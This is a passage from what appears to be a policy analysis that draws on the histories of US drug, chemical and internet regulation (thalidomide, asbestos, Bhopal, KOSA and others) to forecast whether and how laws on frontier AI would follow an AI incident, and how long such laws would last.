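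If some law was likely anyway, the disaster mainly affected what the law contained. A member who voted for the old bill could have been blamed for the next poisoning, and probably few opponents wanted to publicly defend the sale of untested medicines. The deaths had much less effect outside the clause on untested medicines. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, Congress left food and drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, which had weaker penalties. In June, apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residue, still got the House to let courts delay the FDA's regulations, though negotiators from the two chambers later softened the provision. A forecaster should expect an AI disaster to strengthen whichever clause would have prevented it, but to do little for the rest of the bill.

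Even the new clause was weakened somewhat before it became law. Copeland's text amounted to a licence, the strongest outcome on the ladder. The enacted law instead gave the FDA the power to block a new drug, which a company could otherwise sell after submitting safety data. This was still more than the drafters of 1933 had asked for, because they considered a licensing system politically impossible.

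A hastily written law can also entrench a testing method for a long time. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) argues that Congress hurriedly made animal testing part of the drug system in 1938, although animals predict human reactions poorly, and that drug development has depended on it ever since. An AI law written in the weeks after an incident could similarly entrench whatever safety test is popular at the time.

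### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that a German company, Chemie Grünenthal, sold without prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Its American licensee applied to the FDA in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, delayed approval because she was worried by reports of nerve damage. During the delay, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives more than 2,500 cases in Germany and 17 in the United States, while *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) gives the American figure as 12. The drug had reached some 20,000 Americans through company "experiments" that *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990) describes as mostly marketing.

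Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee was then nearing the end of a long campaign against high drug prices. Edgar and Rothman judge that it seemed unlikely to change the law until the thalidomide story broke. The story broke on 15 July 1962, when the Washington Post put Kelsey on its front page as the heroine who had kept a bad drug off the market. Germany and Britain had withdrawn thalidomide eight months earlier, but most Americans had still not heard of it, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. *Power to the People or to the Professionals?*, Melnick's 2011 review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, reports that congressional staff gave the Post the story to promote the FDA's legislation.

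Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the story and four weeks before the midterm elections. Kefauver had to give up his plan to make companies license their patents to competitors, the part most likely to lower prices. In return, the Act replaced the FDA's power to block a drug with a requirement that companies wait for its approval. Companies also had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

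The requirement to prove that a drug works had little to do with thalidomide. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, quoting Hooper and Henderson, points out that the drug did treat anxiety and morning sickness. Its problem was safety, which the 1938 law already covered. Kefauver's bill already contained the effectiveness requirement, and FDA officials had long claimed that they could not judge a drug's safety without asking whether it worked. Melnick summarises Carpenter as arguing that officials used the disasters of both 1937 and 1962 to obtain or confirm powers they had wanted for years. To predict what an AI law will contain, a forecaster should therefore read the proposals that sponsors and agency staff wrote before the incident.

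Thalidomide also made it easier to claim credit for prevention, which is usually difficult because voters can't see the harm they were spared. In 1962 American voters could see that harm in Europe, so Kennedy could give Kelsey a medal in August for preventing it at home. Politicians might win credit for an AI rule in the same way if it kept a model out of their country and the model then did serious harm elsewhere.

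### When delay has victims too

The 1962 Act made new drugs slower and more expensive to develop. According to critics' figures reported by Edgar and Rothman, getting a drug approved took a couple of years and a few million dollars in 1960, and ten years and nearly $100 million on average by the 1970s. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the years before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the Act, and found that the actual number had fallen by more than half. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug purchases.

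Critics called the problem a "drug lag", because useful medicines often reached Europeans first. Others disputed how much of the decline the Act had caused, since companies might have been running out of easy discoveries. Peltzman's estimate depends heavily on a prediction of what would have happened without the Act. Through the 1970s, though, Congress generally sided with the FDA.

Its members had an electoral reason to. Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 of the 100,000 people who took it each year. If approval takes a year longer than necessary, those 1,000 people die, but no family can know that the drug would have saved their relative. If the FDA approves a drug that kills 20 people, their families may well find out, and so may their newspapers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that safety agencies in general tend to give more weight to visible harm to a few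 people than to small chances of benefit for millions. Edgar and Rothman add that FDA staff learned from Kelsey's fame that nobody would win a prize for approving a drug.

AIDS changed this calculation in the 1980s. Many patients knew they had a fatal disease, and they knew which experimental drug they wanted and which agency was blocking it. They organised through groups such as the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), whose members lay outside the FDA's headquarters with painted tombstones blaming the agency for their deaths. These patients could trace their loss to a government decision, as Arnold's theory requires, while they were still alive to vote and protest. The Wall Street Journal, which had long wanted deregulation for business reasons, took their side. A legislator could now support faster approval as a way of helping the sick rather than the drug companies.

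In May 1987 the FDA began letting companies sell some drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases before testing was complete. In the most urgent cases, it could refuse only if the evidence gave no reasonable basis for thinking the drug might work, or showed that the drug posed an unreasonable additional risk. According to Melnick, Carpenter considers the activists' attacks on the agency somewhat unfair, because the FDA had been unusually flexible and their real target was the Reagan administration. But voters may not distinguish between an agency and the administration, so the agency may be blamed anyway.

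Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies would pay the FDA to review their applications, and in exchange the agency would decide within 12 months, or six for priority drugs. Congress shortened the standard period to ten months in 1997. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that opponents thought the arrangement made the FDA too dependent on the industry's money. But the 1962 approval requirement remained in place, and the drug companies had agreed to pay for a better-staffed regulator, which is unsurprising because slow reviews delay their products.

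A binding safety rule on frontier developers may face little opposition of this kind at first, because nobody has come to rely on a model that is still waiting for approval. People do rely on models already in use, and when Anthropic suspended two of its models in June 2026, customers knew exactly what they had lost. Legislators will therefore probably lose more votes by ordering a developer to withdraw a model than by making it wait before release. Delays could also lose them votes if, say, patients with a rare disease came to believe that a delayed model would find them a treatment.

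### Vioxx, and harms that Congress ignored

Merck withdrew its widely used arthritis painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after studies conducted since its approval showed more heart attacks among people who took it. Heart attacks are common in older people anyway, so researchers could show that the drug had caused additional ones but couldn't tell which. According to Melnick, FDA officials who approved drugs based on clinical trials argued with colleagues who studied what happened to patients afterwards. The agency was best known for keeping bad drugs off the market, and it had neglected the drugs it had already approved.

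Congress responded in September 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which allowed the FDA to order further safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale, and to require plans for managing serious risks. Attention probably didn't get the law passed, since three years is a long time for it to last. The FDA's user-fee programme had to be renewed every five years and was about to expire, and without it the agency would have lost money it needed to pay its reviewers. Reformers put the new safety powers in the renewal bill. The renewal was a scheduled window of the kind Kingdon described, and forecasters can find such windows in advance by looking up when existing laws and funding expire.

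Other harms did not promptly lead to a law. Dinitrophenol, a weight-loss drug of the 1930s, killed some users and blinded others. It had been on sale for several years when Campbell complained in 1937, in a statement quoted by Ballentine, that the deaths and blindness were continuing. The FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* lists more products that the old law left on the market, including Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that blinded women, and Radithor, a radium tonic. The agency displayed dangerous goods in an exhibition that a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors", but Copeland's bill remained stuck.

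Dinitrophenol is a useful comparison with the elixir because the agency was the same and much the same bill was pending throughout. The main differences were in the harm. The elixir's victims all died in one autumn, within about three weeks of their first symptoms, after taking one company's product. Dinitrophenol was sold under various brand names and injured scattered users over several years. Timing may explain part of the contrast, since Congress had settled most of the arguments over the bill by 1937, according to Ballentine, and a disaster then faced less resistance than one in 1934.

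| | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Thalidomide | Vioxx | Dinitrophenol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Yes, many of them children | Yes, mostly abroad | Few who could be certain | Yes, but scattered |
| Clear cause | Yes, within days | Yes | In statistics only | Yes, to doctors |
| Named culprit | Massengill | Grünenthal and its US licensee | Merck | Several sellers |
| Ready bill | Yes | Yes | Not until the 2007 renewal | Yes |
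| Trusted agency | Yes | Yes, thanks to Kelsey | Under attack itself | Yes |
| Time to a law | 8 months | Under 3 months from the Post story | 3 years | None until the elixir deaths |

Under the two-year limit suggested earlier, Vioxx and dinitrophenol both count as failures to produce a law, but four famous cases are too few to give a general rate.

### A checklist for an AI incident

The table's rows give six things to check after an AI incident, with the time available replacing the time taken. For victims, a reasonable test is whether a reporter could name and photograph several of them within a week. An attack on a hospital's computers that delayed urgent operations would pass. A theft of ten million customer records might not, although it affected far more people. Advocates also choose which victims the public sees. According to Melnick, African-American men who had taken the elixir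 for venereal disease were by far the largest group of victims, but the FDA drew attention to a photogenic white girl from Oklahoma who had died from it. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* describes how the Secretary of Agriculture printed a victim's photograph and a letter about her death in his official report.

Proving that an AI system caused a disaster is harder than proving that a poison did. Investigators have to show that someone used the model and that the harm would not have happened without it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a power company, the developer can reply that skilled criminals have always done this without AI. The forecaster should look for an admission by the developer or an official finding within about a month of the disaster. The developer usually holds the records that would settle the question, so a law requiring companies to report incidents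 could help later laws pass.

A disaster has a named culprit only if blame settles on someone. AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* reports that even in 1937 the trade press tried to shift the blame, with some articles faulting doctors and others manufacturers. An AI incident has more possible culprits, including the developer, the business that built a product on the model, the person who misused it and the victim whose security was poor. This item is met if victims, officials and most newspapers blame the same developer. If they mostly blame a foreign company or a criminal gang, a trade restriction or a tougher criminal law becomes more likely than a safety rule.

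A bill that is ready when a disaster happens need not already contain the remedy, as both 1938 and 1962 show. It needs a legal text, sponsors from both parties and some progress through committee, so that legislators can add a new clause to it. The forecaster should check whether the bill as written would have prevented the incident and, if not, who is drafting the clause that would. A bill that expires at the end of a Congress is set back but can still pass later, since its sponsor can reintroduce it, as Copeland did in each new Congress.

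Legislators find it easier to hand over a decision they don't want to make when there is a trusted agency to take it. In 1937, the FDA had just shown what its inspectors could do with a weak law. For AI, it matters whether an agency already has technical staff, whether members of both parties speak well of it, and whether it warned of the danger beforehand. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious candidate in the United States. But if CAISI had examined the model involved in the disaster and raised no objection, it could share the blame with the company, as the FDA did over Vioxx.

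Last, the forecaster should count the weeks in which the legislature could hold a vote before its next long recess or election, and compare them with how long attention lasted after similar events. Leaders can hold a vote quickly if they want one, as in 1962, but if an incident happens a week before Congress leaves town, attention to it will probably have faded by the time members return.

The items on the checklist do not matter equally, so the forecaster should not simply count them. No law followed the dinitrophenol injuries, even though a bill was ready and the agency was trusted, which suggests that these can't make up for scattered victims and the lack of a single culprit. In the Vioxx case there was a culprit, but reform still had to wait for a convenient bill. The forecaster should start with the rate found in past cases and raise or lower it according to which items are missing and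 whether anyone could supply them in time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a serious objection to relying on this pattern. He argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work for dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because nobody would be able to learn from the error. A first AI disaster might be of that kind, or might leave a government too damaged to legislate normally. Thalidomide partly answers the objection, since Congress adopted its strictest drug rule after fewer than 20 known cases at home, which shows that smaller incidents, near misses and harm abroad can be enough. But legislators can also ignore smaller harms for years, as they did with dinitrophenol, and small AI disasters may not come before large ones.

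The forecaster can allow for this by treating the largest disasters separately. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a serious AI incident in the next two years, and one such incident in ten would be too large for ordinary lawmaking. The checklist then applies to 27 of the 30 percentage points. The remaining 3 per cent chance barely affects the odds that a bill will pass, but it is a strong reason to pass one before a disaster happens.

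## Judging from chemical regulation how strong a law will be and whether it lasts

Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people within weeks, and the public soon knew why. Asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre, usually takes 20 to 40 years to cause disease. Many chemical harms are this slow, so chemical regulation shows better than drug regulation how legislators respond to a danger that specialists know about and voters don't. It also shows what can happen to a law after it passes. In 1976 Congress gave regulators wide powers over chemicals, but they could hardly use them, and Congress took 40 years to fix the problem.

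### Four ways to treat a dangerous industry

Charlotte Twight's *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* starts from the time and effort voters need to learn about a harm and organise against it. Some of this effort is unavoidable, because lung disease is a complicated subject. Officeholders can add to it, which Twight calls "transaction-cost augmentation". They can give a law a flattering name, hide what it costs, attach a favour to a bill that is sure to pass, or spread a harm across so many people that nobody has much reason to protest. They are more likely to do this when the issue is complex, a respectable excuse is available and their party or the president approves, and less likely when the press is paying attention.

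| Stance | When it pays | What legislators do |
|---|---|---|
| Open credit claiming | The people harmed lose little each, or don't know they are losing | Help the industry in public |
| Concealed credit claiming | Specialists know about the harm, but most voters don't | Help the industry quietly and play down the danger |
| Early blame avoidance | Voters know about the danger but can't judge the remedies | Hand the problem to agencies and accept rules with technical loopholes |
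| Full blame avoidance | The harm is severe, widely known and impossible to hide | Side with the victims, blame others and perhaps regulate too much |

Legislators move down the table when events outside their control, such as lawsuits or press coverage, make the harm easier to discover. In this model, legislators who learn that an industry is killing people turn against it only once they can no longer keep voters from finding out.

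Twight tested the model on American asbestos policy. In the 1920s, when few members of Congress knew of any danger, Congress openly helped the industry by taxing imported asbestos products. Industry witnesses passed samples around the hearing room.

By the 1930s some officials knew that asbestos harmed health. The US Bureau of Mines told a company in 1932 that asbestos dust was among the most dangerous dusts people breathed, and the Public Health Service reported on sick workers in 1935 and 1938. Yet the government kept helping the industry, though less visibly. After the Second World War it bought low-grade asbestos for the national stockpile, although insiders admitted the country already had all it needed for defence. As late as 1963 it would pay up to half the cost of exploring for more asbestos. From 1935 to 1963 the Bureau of Mines' yearbook summarised the literature on asbestos without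 mentioning a single article about its health hazards.

Around 1970 the danger of asbestos became impossible to hide, as wartime shipyard workers fell ill and their lawsuits drew press coverage. Congress gave several agencies power over asbestos, but their rules were weaker than they looked. The workplace limit fell from 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air in 1971 to 2 in 1976. A worker breathes 6 to 10 million cubic centimetres of air in a shift, so the 1976 limit still allowed 12 to 20 million fibres per shift, and that excluded the shortest fibres. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned "visible emissions" from asbestos factories, although fibres too small to see were highly toxic.

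From about 1986 Congress sided firmly with the victims. It ordered EPA to write rules on asbestos in schools, and EPA promised to propose whatever a committee of interested groups could agree on. If the rules failed, Congress could blame EPA, and EPA could blame the committee. In 1989 EPA banned most asbestos products. Critics thought both the school rules and the ban went too far. Twight's model predicts this sequence, in which regulation is "first late, then inadequate, and finally perhaps excessive".

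The main test of the model is when legislators restricted asbestos. The government knew of the harm by the early 1940s, but legislators waited about 30 years, until it could no longer be concealed, so the government's knowledge alone did not prompt them to act. It would have counted against the model if Congress had restricted asbestos in the 1940s or 1950s, while the public was still unaware of the harm, or if it had still been openly promoting the industry in the late 1980s.

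This support is weaker than it seems. Twight accepts that most members of Congress knew little before 1970, because the knowledge was largely confined to bodies such as the Navy and the Bureau of Mines. Weaver's theory that politicians respond to the costs they perceive could therefore explain the delay almost as well. Congress also passed laws on many other environmental hazards in the early 1970s, so asbestos rules might have come then anyway. Twight's polling evidence of public awareness dates from 1978, well after the change it is meant to explain.

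Even so, under the model, a forecaster should watch for when voters learn about a danger, which may be decades after experts do. Lawsuits, leaks and compulsory incident reports could therefore matter more for frontier AI than another scientific paper. The model also implies that the first rules after an alarm will contain loopholes that only specialists notice, and California's computing threshold could become one.

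### The chemicals law of 1976

President Nixon proposed a general law on toxic chemicals in February 1971. The House and Senate each passed a version in 1972 and again in 1973, but they could not agree on how closely EPA should screen new chemicals before companies sold them. According to *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, a legislative history published in 1977, the first attempt died when the session ended, and the second spent more than a year in a committee of negotiators from both chambers.

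Several events helped end the stalemate. In July 1975, news broke that a pesticide called Kepone had poisoned dozens of workers at a Virginia factory, and Creager (2021), in *To Test or Not to Test*, credits the scandal with reviving the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* cites industrial chemicals in the Hudson River, contaminated farm produce in Michigan and the threat to the ozone layer. It also partly credits better estimates of the law's cost. Dow Chemical had predicted $2 billion a year and EPA at most $141.5 million. Congress's auditors reviewed the studies and cautiously favoured $100 million to $200 million. An independent estimate like this can reduce M in the payoff formula, the votes a legislator expects to lose to claims about jobs.

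The industry was divided. Dow planned a letter-writing campaign and offered people ready-made paragraphs. Rohm and Haas, which was facing litigation over workers' deaths, allegedly from lung cancer, supported a fairly strict Senate bill. By 1976 manufacturers expected a Democrat to win the presidency and doubted they would be offered a more lenient bill later. The House then took up what Environmental Law Reporter's *In Anticipation* (1976) called a "bipartisan, industry-supported" text. On 28 September the final bill passed the Senate 73 to 6 and the House 360 to 35. President Ford signed it three weeks before the election.

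A lopsided vote after five years of deadlock should make a forecaster suspicious. Supporters may have won the argument, but opponents may also have got what they needed in the text. Opponents of this Act got a great deal. Creager quotes an industry lawyer who helped write the Act and later called it "a failed statute".

About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when EPA began its reviews, and the Act let companies keep selling them without testing. EPA could order tests only after making certain findings, usually that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk and that existing data could not settle the question. It often could not make those findings without the test results it was seeking. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), testimony from Congress's auditors, reported that a testing rule could take two to ten years to complete. By then, EPA had required tests for about 200 chemicals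 and restricted five in more than three decades.

Companies had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical and hand over any safety data they had. About 85 per cent of these notices contained no health or safety tests. Creager explains that the Act gave companies a reason not to test. A simple test for genetic damage cost only $1,000 to $2,000, but a bad result could lead EPA to demand much more expensive tests. Drug companies, which have to prove that their products are safe, run such simple tests routinely.

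The 1976 Act sat on the fourth rung of the ladder of outcomes because EPA could ban a chemical, but in practice it did little more for most existing chemicals than a voluntary commitment would have done. A forecaster should therefore also record who has to prove what, and what happens if nobody does. A law that made frontier developers report dangerous test results without making them run tests would likewise reward them for not testing. A law that exempted every model already on the market would leave out the models people were using.

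A law's strength also depends on whether it requires an agency to act or only allows it to. While Congress was debating the bill, Gus Speth of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned that giving EPA powers without a duty to use them would produce "some regulation of toxic substances but not much".

### How the asbestos ban failed

EPA began work on an asbestos rule in 1979 and took ten years to finish it. The rule would have banned most asbestos products in three stages. EPA estimated that it would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how one valued future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life saved.

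Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court held that the ban lacked the "substantial evidence" the Act required, partly because EPA had not let the public comment on some of its exposure estimates. The Act also required EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would work, but EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing instead of showing that milder measures, such as warning labels, would be inadequate. EPA did not reissue the ban, and for the next 25 years it restricted no other existing chemical under that part of the Act.

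In *Unreasonable Risk*, Rothschild (2023) draws on EPA's archives to dispute the widespread conclusion that the Act had made an asbestos ban impossible. EPA had refused to put numbers on many of the health benefits, although it had the information to do so, and it had lost time arguing with the White House budget office over which agency should deal with asbestos. On this account, EPA could have met the Act's standard. Still, the standard was demanding, since EPA failed to meet it after ten years of work on a substance known to kill.

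A frontier AI regulator would find it even harder, because EPA could draw on decades of death records. An official who wanted to block an AI model because it might help someone carry out an attack would have no such records, and a court applying the 1976 standard might well side with the developer. Phrases such as "least burdensome" and "substantial evidence" can therefore decide how strong a law is, though few voters will read them. A legislator can vote for a widely publicized regulatory power, accept a colleague's amendment to the standard of proof, and tell both supporters and opponents of regulation that they won.

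The failure of the ban did legislators little harm, partly because the problem was already shrinking. The American Academy of Actuaries (2002) puts the peak of American asbestos use at nearly a million tons in 1973, long before the ban. Workplace rules and lawsuits had since made asbestos much less attractive to manufacturers.

### Why Congress chose disclosure after Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands. Union Carbide, the American company that owned just over half of the business running the plant, made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a leak of a different chemical there sent more than 100 people to hospital, which made it hard to dismiss Bhopal as a foreign problem.

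President Reagan signed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act on 17 October 1986, about 22 months after Bhopal and just inside the two-year limit suggested earlier. Companies had to tell local officials about the hazardous chemicals they stored. Larger factories also had to report their releases of about 300 toxic chemicals each year, and EPA had to publish the figures. The Act did not limit those releases. Congress did not require companies to take steps to prevent accidents until it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, nearly six years after Bhopal.

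Disclosure was easier to pass for several reasons. EPA did not have to prove that a chemical was dangerous at a particular dose, which had been the hardest part of the 1976 Act. Companies faced paperwork but no ban, so they had less reason to threaten closures. Members of Congress who opposed the bill would have had to explain why families should not know what a nearby factory was releasing. Some states already had right-to-know laws, which showed that companies could comply. Sponsors could also attach disclosure to a bill Congress already wanted to pass, because the taxes that paid for cleaning up toxic waste sites had expired in 1985 and needed renewal.

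Even so, the House voted by only 212 to 211 in December 1985 to make companies report releases of chemicals that cause long-term illnesses such as cancer. A forecaster should not assume that industry will accept a disclosure bill without opposition, even after a disaster on this scale.

James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that the companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day EPA first released the data. Reporters and local campaigners came to depend on the yearly figures. EPA relaxed the reporting rules in 2006, and Congress restored them in 2009. In Twight's framework, disclosure makes a harm easier to learn about, so a law on the second rung of the ladder can make a stricter one more likely. But it may also reduce pressure for one by letting legislators say they have acted.

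### The bargain of 2016

For decades after the asbestos ruling, reformers could not win enough Republican support to amend the 1976 Act. That changed as states passed their own laws on harmful chemicals, which numbered more than 1,100 by the 2010s, according to Rothschild. A manufacturer cannot easily make a different toy for each state, so one state's ban could change what a company sold everywhere. After Maine restricted bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, Hasbro removed it from all its toys. The chemical industry began pressing Republicans for a uniform federal law.

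Such companies want preemption so much because it can determine whether a federal rule saves them money or adds to their costs. Suppose complying with state rules costs a company $50 million a year and a stronger federal rule would cost $30 million. If the federal rule replaces the state rules, the company saves $20 million. If it has to comply with both, it could pay $80 million. Before the states act, the company has no reason to want either bill, but afterward it will lobby for the one that preempts state rules and against the one that doesn't, even if their safety requirements are identical.

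Congress passed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety Act in 2016, by 403 to 12 in the House and without a recorded vote in the Senate. The Act required EPA to review existing chemicals on a schedule and let it order tests without first writing a rule. EPA could not consider cost when deciding whether a chemical was safe enough, and it no longer had to choose the least burdensome remedy. In return, the industry got broader preemption of state rules. States generally cannot add new restrictions on a chemical while EPA is fully reviewing it, or once EPA has restricted it or found it safe. The Act protected many older state rules.

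Rothschild thinks Democrats struck a bad bargain because they gave up state powers mainly to remove cost-benefit analysis from decisions about risk, when EPA's real failure had been in measuring health harms. Later events give some support to both sides. In 2017 EPA decided that its reviews could ignore "legacy uses", such as asbestos already in buildings, and EPA (2021) acknowledges that a court rejected this in 2019. In March 2024, eight years after the new Act passed, the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, which the old Act had not made possible.

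Tying preemption to EPA's work on each chemical was a useful safeguard, because states kept their powers over chemicals that EPA ignored. A law that displaced state rules on the day it passed would give companies what they bargained for while the public waited for an agency to act. A forecaster assessing any preemption deal, including one over state AI laws, should check whether states regain their powers if the federal agency does nothing.

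### How a rule can end without a vote against it

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to set security standards for plants with chemicals that terrorists might steal or release. It put the programme in a spending bill and set it to expire after three years. Congress kept renewing it, and by 2023 it covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. Inspectors reviewed the plants' security plans, and the government checked the names of people with access against a list of suspected terrorists.

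The programme was due to expire on 27 July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, and the chemical industry's main trade association supported the extension. In the Senate, Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to passing it without a recorded vote, and the leaders did not find time for one before the August recess, so the programme lapsed. Companies could keep their fences and guards, and many probably did, but the government could no longer require them. More than two years later, Congress had still not restored the programme.

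Politicians' fear of blame protects a rule only when someone has to take a visible step to end it. Almost no member had voted against the programme, so voters had nobody obvious to blame. If terrorists had attacked a plant the following year, voters might have punished Paul, but most senators could have said they had supported the extension.

In 2025 and 2026, pressure to loosen US chemical rules came mostly from the executive branch. EPA told a court in June 2025 that it would reconsider the new asbestos ban, but dropped the plan within weeks. In July, President Trump exempted some chemical plants from recent limits on toxic air pollution for two years. In September, EPA proposed judging each use of a chemical separately and considering workers' protective equipment, both of which would make it easier to find a use safe. None of these actions needed a vote in Congress. EPA's reversal on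 asbestos suggests that officials are more careful with a danger most voters have heard of.

The 2016 Act also gave its opponents an opening, because it let EPA charge companies fees for only ten years, until June 2026, after which Congress had to renew them. In January 2026 House Republicans published a draft that would renew the fees but also loosen the review of new chemicals. An expiry date can help reformers, as it did after Vioxx, but it is just as useful to people who want to weaken a law.

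The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, puts the burden of proof on companies. Stephenson explains that they generally have to supply data on the effects of their chemicals, whereas the 1976 American law made EPA show that it needed the data. The EU adopted REACH in 2006, and companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by the last major deadline in 2018. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed simpler rules on chemical labels, cosmetics and fertilisers, and the EU later postponed new labelling requirements from July 2026 to January 2028. A broader revision of REACH, which the Commission had promised in 2020, missed another deadline. The duty to register chemicals remained in place throughout. Companies had already paid for their registrations, so abolishing the duty would have saved them much less than blocking new requirements.

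### Signs that a rule will last

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) followed several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, and later Congresses put many of them back. Each tax break had organised beneficiaries, while nobody lobbied for the public that gained from a simpler system. Airline deregulation lasted because airlines rebuilt their routes, new companies entered the market and the agency that had controlled fares closed, leaving few influential people who wanted the old system back. Patashnik concluded that a reform lasts if it changes which groups have power and leads them to make investments that depend on it, and that good intentions and a large majority in the original vote are not enough.

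To judge whether a frontier AI rule will last, a forecaster can look for groups that would lose something if it were repealed. The public benefits most, but voters seldom reward politicians for preventing harm. Illinois's audit requirement may have a better chance of lasting because it gives auditing firms work, some of which they would lose if the state repealed it. Insurers and hospitals that relied on the audits might also defend the requirement. A law supported only by the campaigners who passed it is at risk once their donors turn to other causes.

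Spending money to comply with a law can turn a company from an opponent of the law into a defender. Suppose a developer spends $50 million to build a testing system that a law requires, and then $5 million a year to run it. Repeal would save the developer only the $5 million a year, but it would save a new competitor the $50 million as well. The established company might therefore prefer to keep the law. This can happen only after the company has spent the money, so a delayed start like the SAFE AI Act's leaves a period when companies still have much to gain from stopping the law, as they did in Colorado.

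A rule also needs funding that opponents cannot easily cut off. Fees from developers are safer than an annual appropriation from Congress, as long as the power to charge them does not expire. Drug companies accepted such fees because they wanted faster approvals, but if an AI agency's job is to investigate models already on sale, developers may prefer it to be short of staff.

The plant security programme lapsed even though it had industry support and companies had already paid to comply, so a forecaster should first check whether a law has an expiry date. A permanent law stays in force unless its opponents get a repeal through Congress, but supporters of a law that expires have to get every renewal through. Even if every renewal had a 90 per cent chance of success, the law would have only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five.

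## Judging from internet regulation whether a popular bill will become law

Most parents already worry about what their children see online, whereas voters took decades to learn what asbestos did. In July 2024 Senator Blumenthal told the Senate, according to the Congressional Record, that Congress had held dozens of hearings on the internet and that there was broad agreement on the need to act. That month the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Blumenthal had written with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but the House never voted on it. In March 2018 the Senate voted 97 to 2 to remove some of the legal immunity of websites that help sex traffickers, and the president signed that bill three weeks later. The size of the Senate majority can't explain why only one of these bills became law.

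### Why the last chamber's vote counts for more

The 2018 law, known as FOSTA, made an exception to Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The classified advertising site Backpage had used that protection to defeat lawsuits by girls whom traffickers had sold through its advertisements. The House passed FOSTA first, by 388 to 25, and the Senate then passed the same text, so senators knew they were making law.

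The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after the victim complains. The Senate passed it first, without a recorded vote, in February 2025. In April the House passed the Senate's text by 409 to 2, knowing that the bill would go straight to the president.

The Senate voted on KOSA before the House did, passing it 91 to 3. The bill would place a duty of care on platforms, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to children. OPB's *Senate passes bill to protect kids online and make tech companies accountable* (2024) reported that Speaker Johnson had promised to look for consensus but had not said whether the House would vote. Senators could therefore take a popular position without knowing whether the bill would ever take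 effect.

Suppose voting yes on a bill gains a senator 1,000 votes at the next election, but the bill's side effects would lose the senator 5,000 if it became law. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the other chamber will pass it, the senator can expect a net gain of 500 votes (1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000). If the chance is 50 per cent, the senator can expect a net loss of 1,500. The senator gains by voting yes only while the chance is below 20 per cent, so a bill can win a larger majority when it is less likely to become law. In the last chamber to vote on an agreed text, only a veto can still stop the bill, so members have to take into account nearly all the votes they would lose if it became law.

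Bringing KOSA to a Senate vote took some effort. Communications Daily's *Wyden and Paul Maintain Roadblock Against Schumer on Kids’ Bill* (2024) explained that two senators' opposition kept the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, from passing it by unanimous consent. He had to spend several days of floor time on it, which leaders rarely do for a bill they don't care about. But Schumer was a Democrat and Republicans controlled the House, so Republicans would get the blame if the bill died there.

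### Who was harmed and what the companies offered

| Measure | Who was harmed | Who could claim credit | Who could quietly stop it | What companies offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTA, 2018 | Girls sold through Backpage | Sponsors in both parties | Committee chairs | Support for a narrower text |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Women and girls in real or faked images | Sponsors and Melania Trump | House leaders | Their own removal tools, then support |
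| Britain's Online Safety Act, 2023 | Children shown self-harm material | The government | Ministers, by delay | Parental controls and their own moderation |
| Australia's under-16 ban, 2024 | Teenagers harmed by bullying and other content | Both main parties | Ministers, by delay | Teen accounts, or age checks by app stores |
| US privacy law | Facebook users whose data leaked | Committee leaders | The Speaker and committee chairs | A national law replacing state laws |
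| KOSA | Children, some of whom died | Blackburn and Blumenthal | House leaders | Teen accounts and parental controls |

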